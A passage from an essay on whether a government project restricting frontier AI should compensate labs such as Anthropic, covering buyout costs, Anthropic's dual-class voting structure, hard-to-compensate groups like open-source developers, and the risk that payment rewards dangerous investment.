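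Paying the two labs to accept a ban and keep the rest of their business would cost much less. If they faced a 65% loss and had a 20% chance of winning, they should together want about $450 billion, minus what they would save by not fighting. At a 5% chance, they should want about $110 billion. An early court ruling for the government could therefore save it hundreds of billions of dollars. If the members financed $450 billion with bonds at 4%, the interest would be $18 billion a year, about 15 times CERN's annual budget. Rich countries could afford that, but it would be hard to defend to voters.

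A government could also wait for prices to fall. In August 2026, when investors were losing confidence in AI stocks, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposed turning failed labs into public agencies, with no "golden parachute" for executives or investors. V would then be small, and so would the necessary payment. But the market didn't reject Anthropic, whose shares opened on November 19 at 34% above the offer price, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026).

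Threatening to nationalize the labs might bring prices down sooner, but it would probably also drive away investors and staff, as jhallard argues, and leave the project with less worth buying.

### Who can accept an offer

The condition treats a company as one decision-maker with one price, but at Anthropic the people who would decide are mostly not the people who would receive the money. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the classes of stock in the company's October 2026 filing.

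| Who holds the shares | Power over an offer |
| --- | --- |
| The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | One share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share that elects a majority of the board |
| Public investors | The other 49.9% of the general vote |
| Amazon, Google and other partners | Almost no votes |

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), employees have another class of stock with voting rights only on certain protections.

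The type of offer determines who must approve it. The board could normally settle a lawsuit or end a lobbying campaign without asking shareholders. Selling the whole company would generally require the board and a majority of shareholder votes, so the founders' share and the directors chosen by the trust would both matter. Public investors could vote unanimously for a generous price and still lose. Their votes would matter more if a majority of the founders couldn't agree, because the votes attached to the founders' share would then be cast in the same proportions as the public's.

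More money might not persuade the founders either. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $29 billion in early December, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose against shareholders' returns. The directors could accept a low offer from a project they considered safer than competition, or refuse a high one from a project they distrusted. The project might get further by offering Anthropic's leaders a say in safety rules than by raising its offer. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so persuading the trustees alone wouldn't be enough.

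Among other labs, OpenAI has a board appointed by a nonprofit foundation, while founders hold most of the votes at Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. A project could end up negotiating with a few dozen people, most of whom are already very rich.

### People whom money reaches poorly

Nobody can sign a settlement on behalf of all open-source developers, because they work for many companies and universities or for themselves. A promise to release the weights of older models once they were safe would suit most of these developers better than cash, but the project might not be willing to release many.

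Future entrants are even harder to compensate, because they don't exist when the project starts. Offering to pay anyone later restricted by a lower compute limit would encourage people to start AI companies just to claim the money. A fixed cutoff date would prevent that, but companies founded after it would get no compensation and would have strong reason to fight the restrictions.

Payment also does little to win over people who oppose a state monopoly on principle. Willkie sold Tennessee Electric in August 1939 but still ran for president against Franklin Roosevelt the following year. A large settlement could even create opponents. Supporters of Sanders's plan to take half of the labs' stock would probably oppose paying the labs' investors hundreds of billions of dollars, and voters who distrust AI companies might too.

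### Does payment reward dangerous investment?

If frontier AI is dangerous enough to ban, paying the companies that built it seems perverse and could encourage more of the same investment. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and will be worth $14 billion if private training stays legal and nothing if the government bans it. With an even chance of a ban, it is worth $7 billion on average, so investors shouldn't build it. But if they expect the government to pay the full $14 billion after a ban, they should build it. The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro similarly showed in 1984 that landowners who expect full compensation may build too much on property the government might take.

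Supporters of payment can reply that today's investors mostly bought shares hoping for profits, not a buyout. They can also argue that a few hundred billion dollars would be a reasonable price for avoiding years of unsafe competition. If resistance would delay the ban by two years, refusing to pay could allow a greater amount of dangerous training than paying would encourage.

That reply is persuasive for money that investors committed before anyone seriously proposed a ban. It is weaker for anything they build afterward, so founders should announce early that later investments won't qualify. They could also value companies as of an earlier date. But Anthropic's investors wouldn't voluntarily accept the price of September 2025, when the company was worth about a twelfth as much, so using a date that early would require a law.
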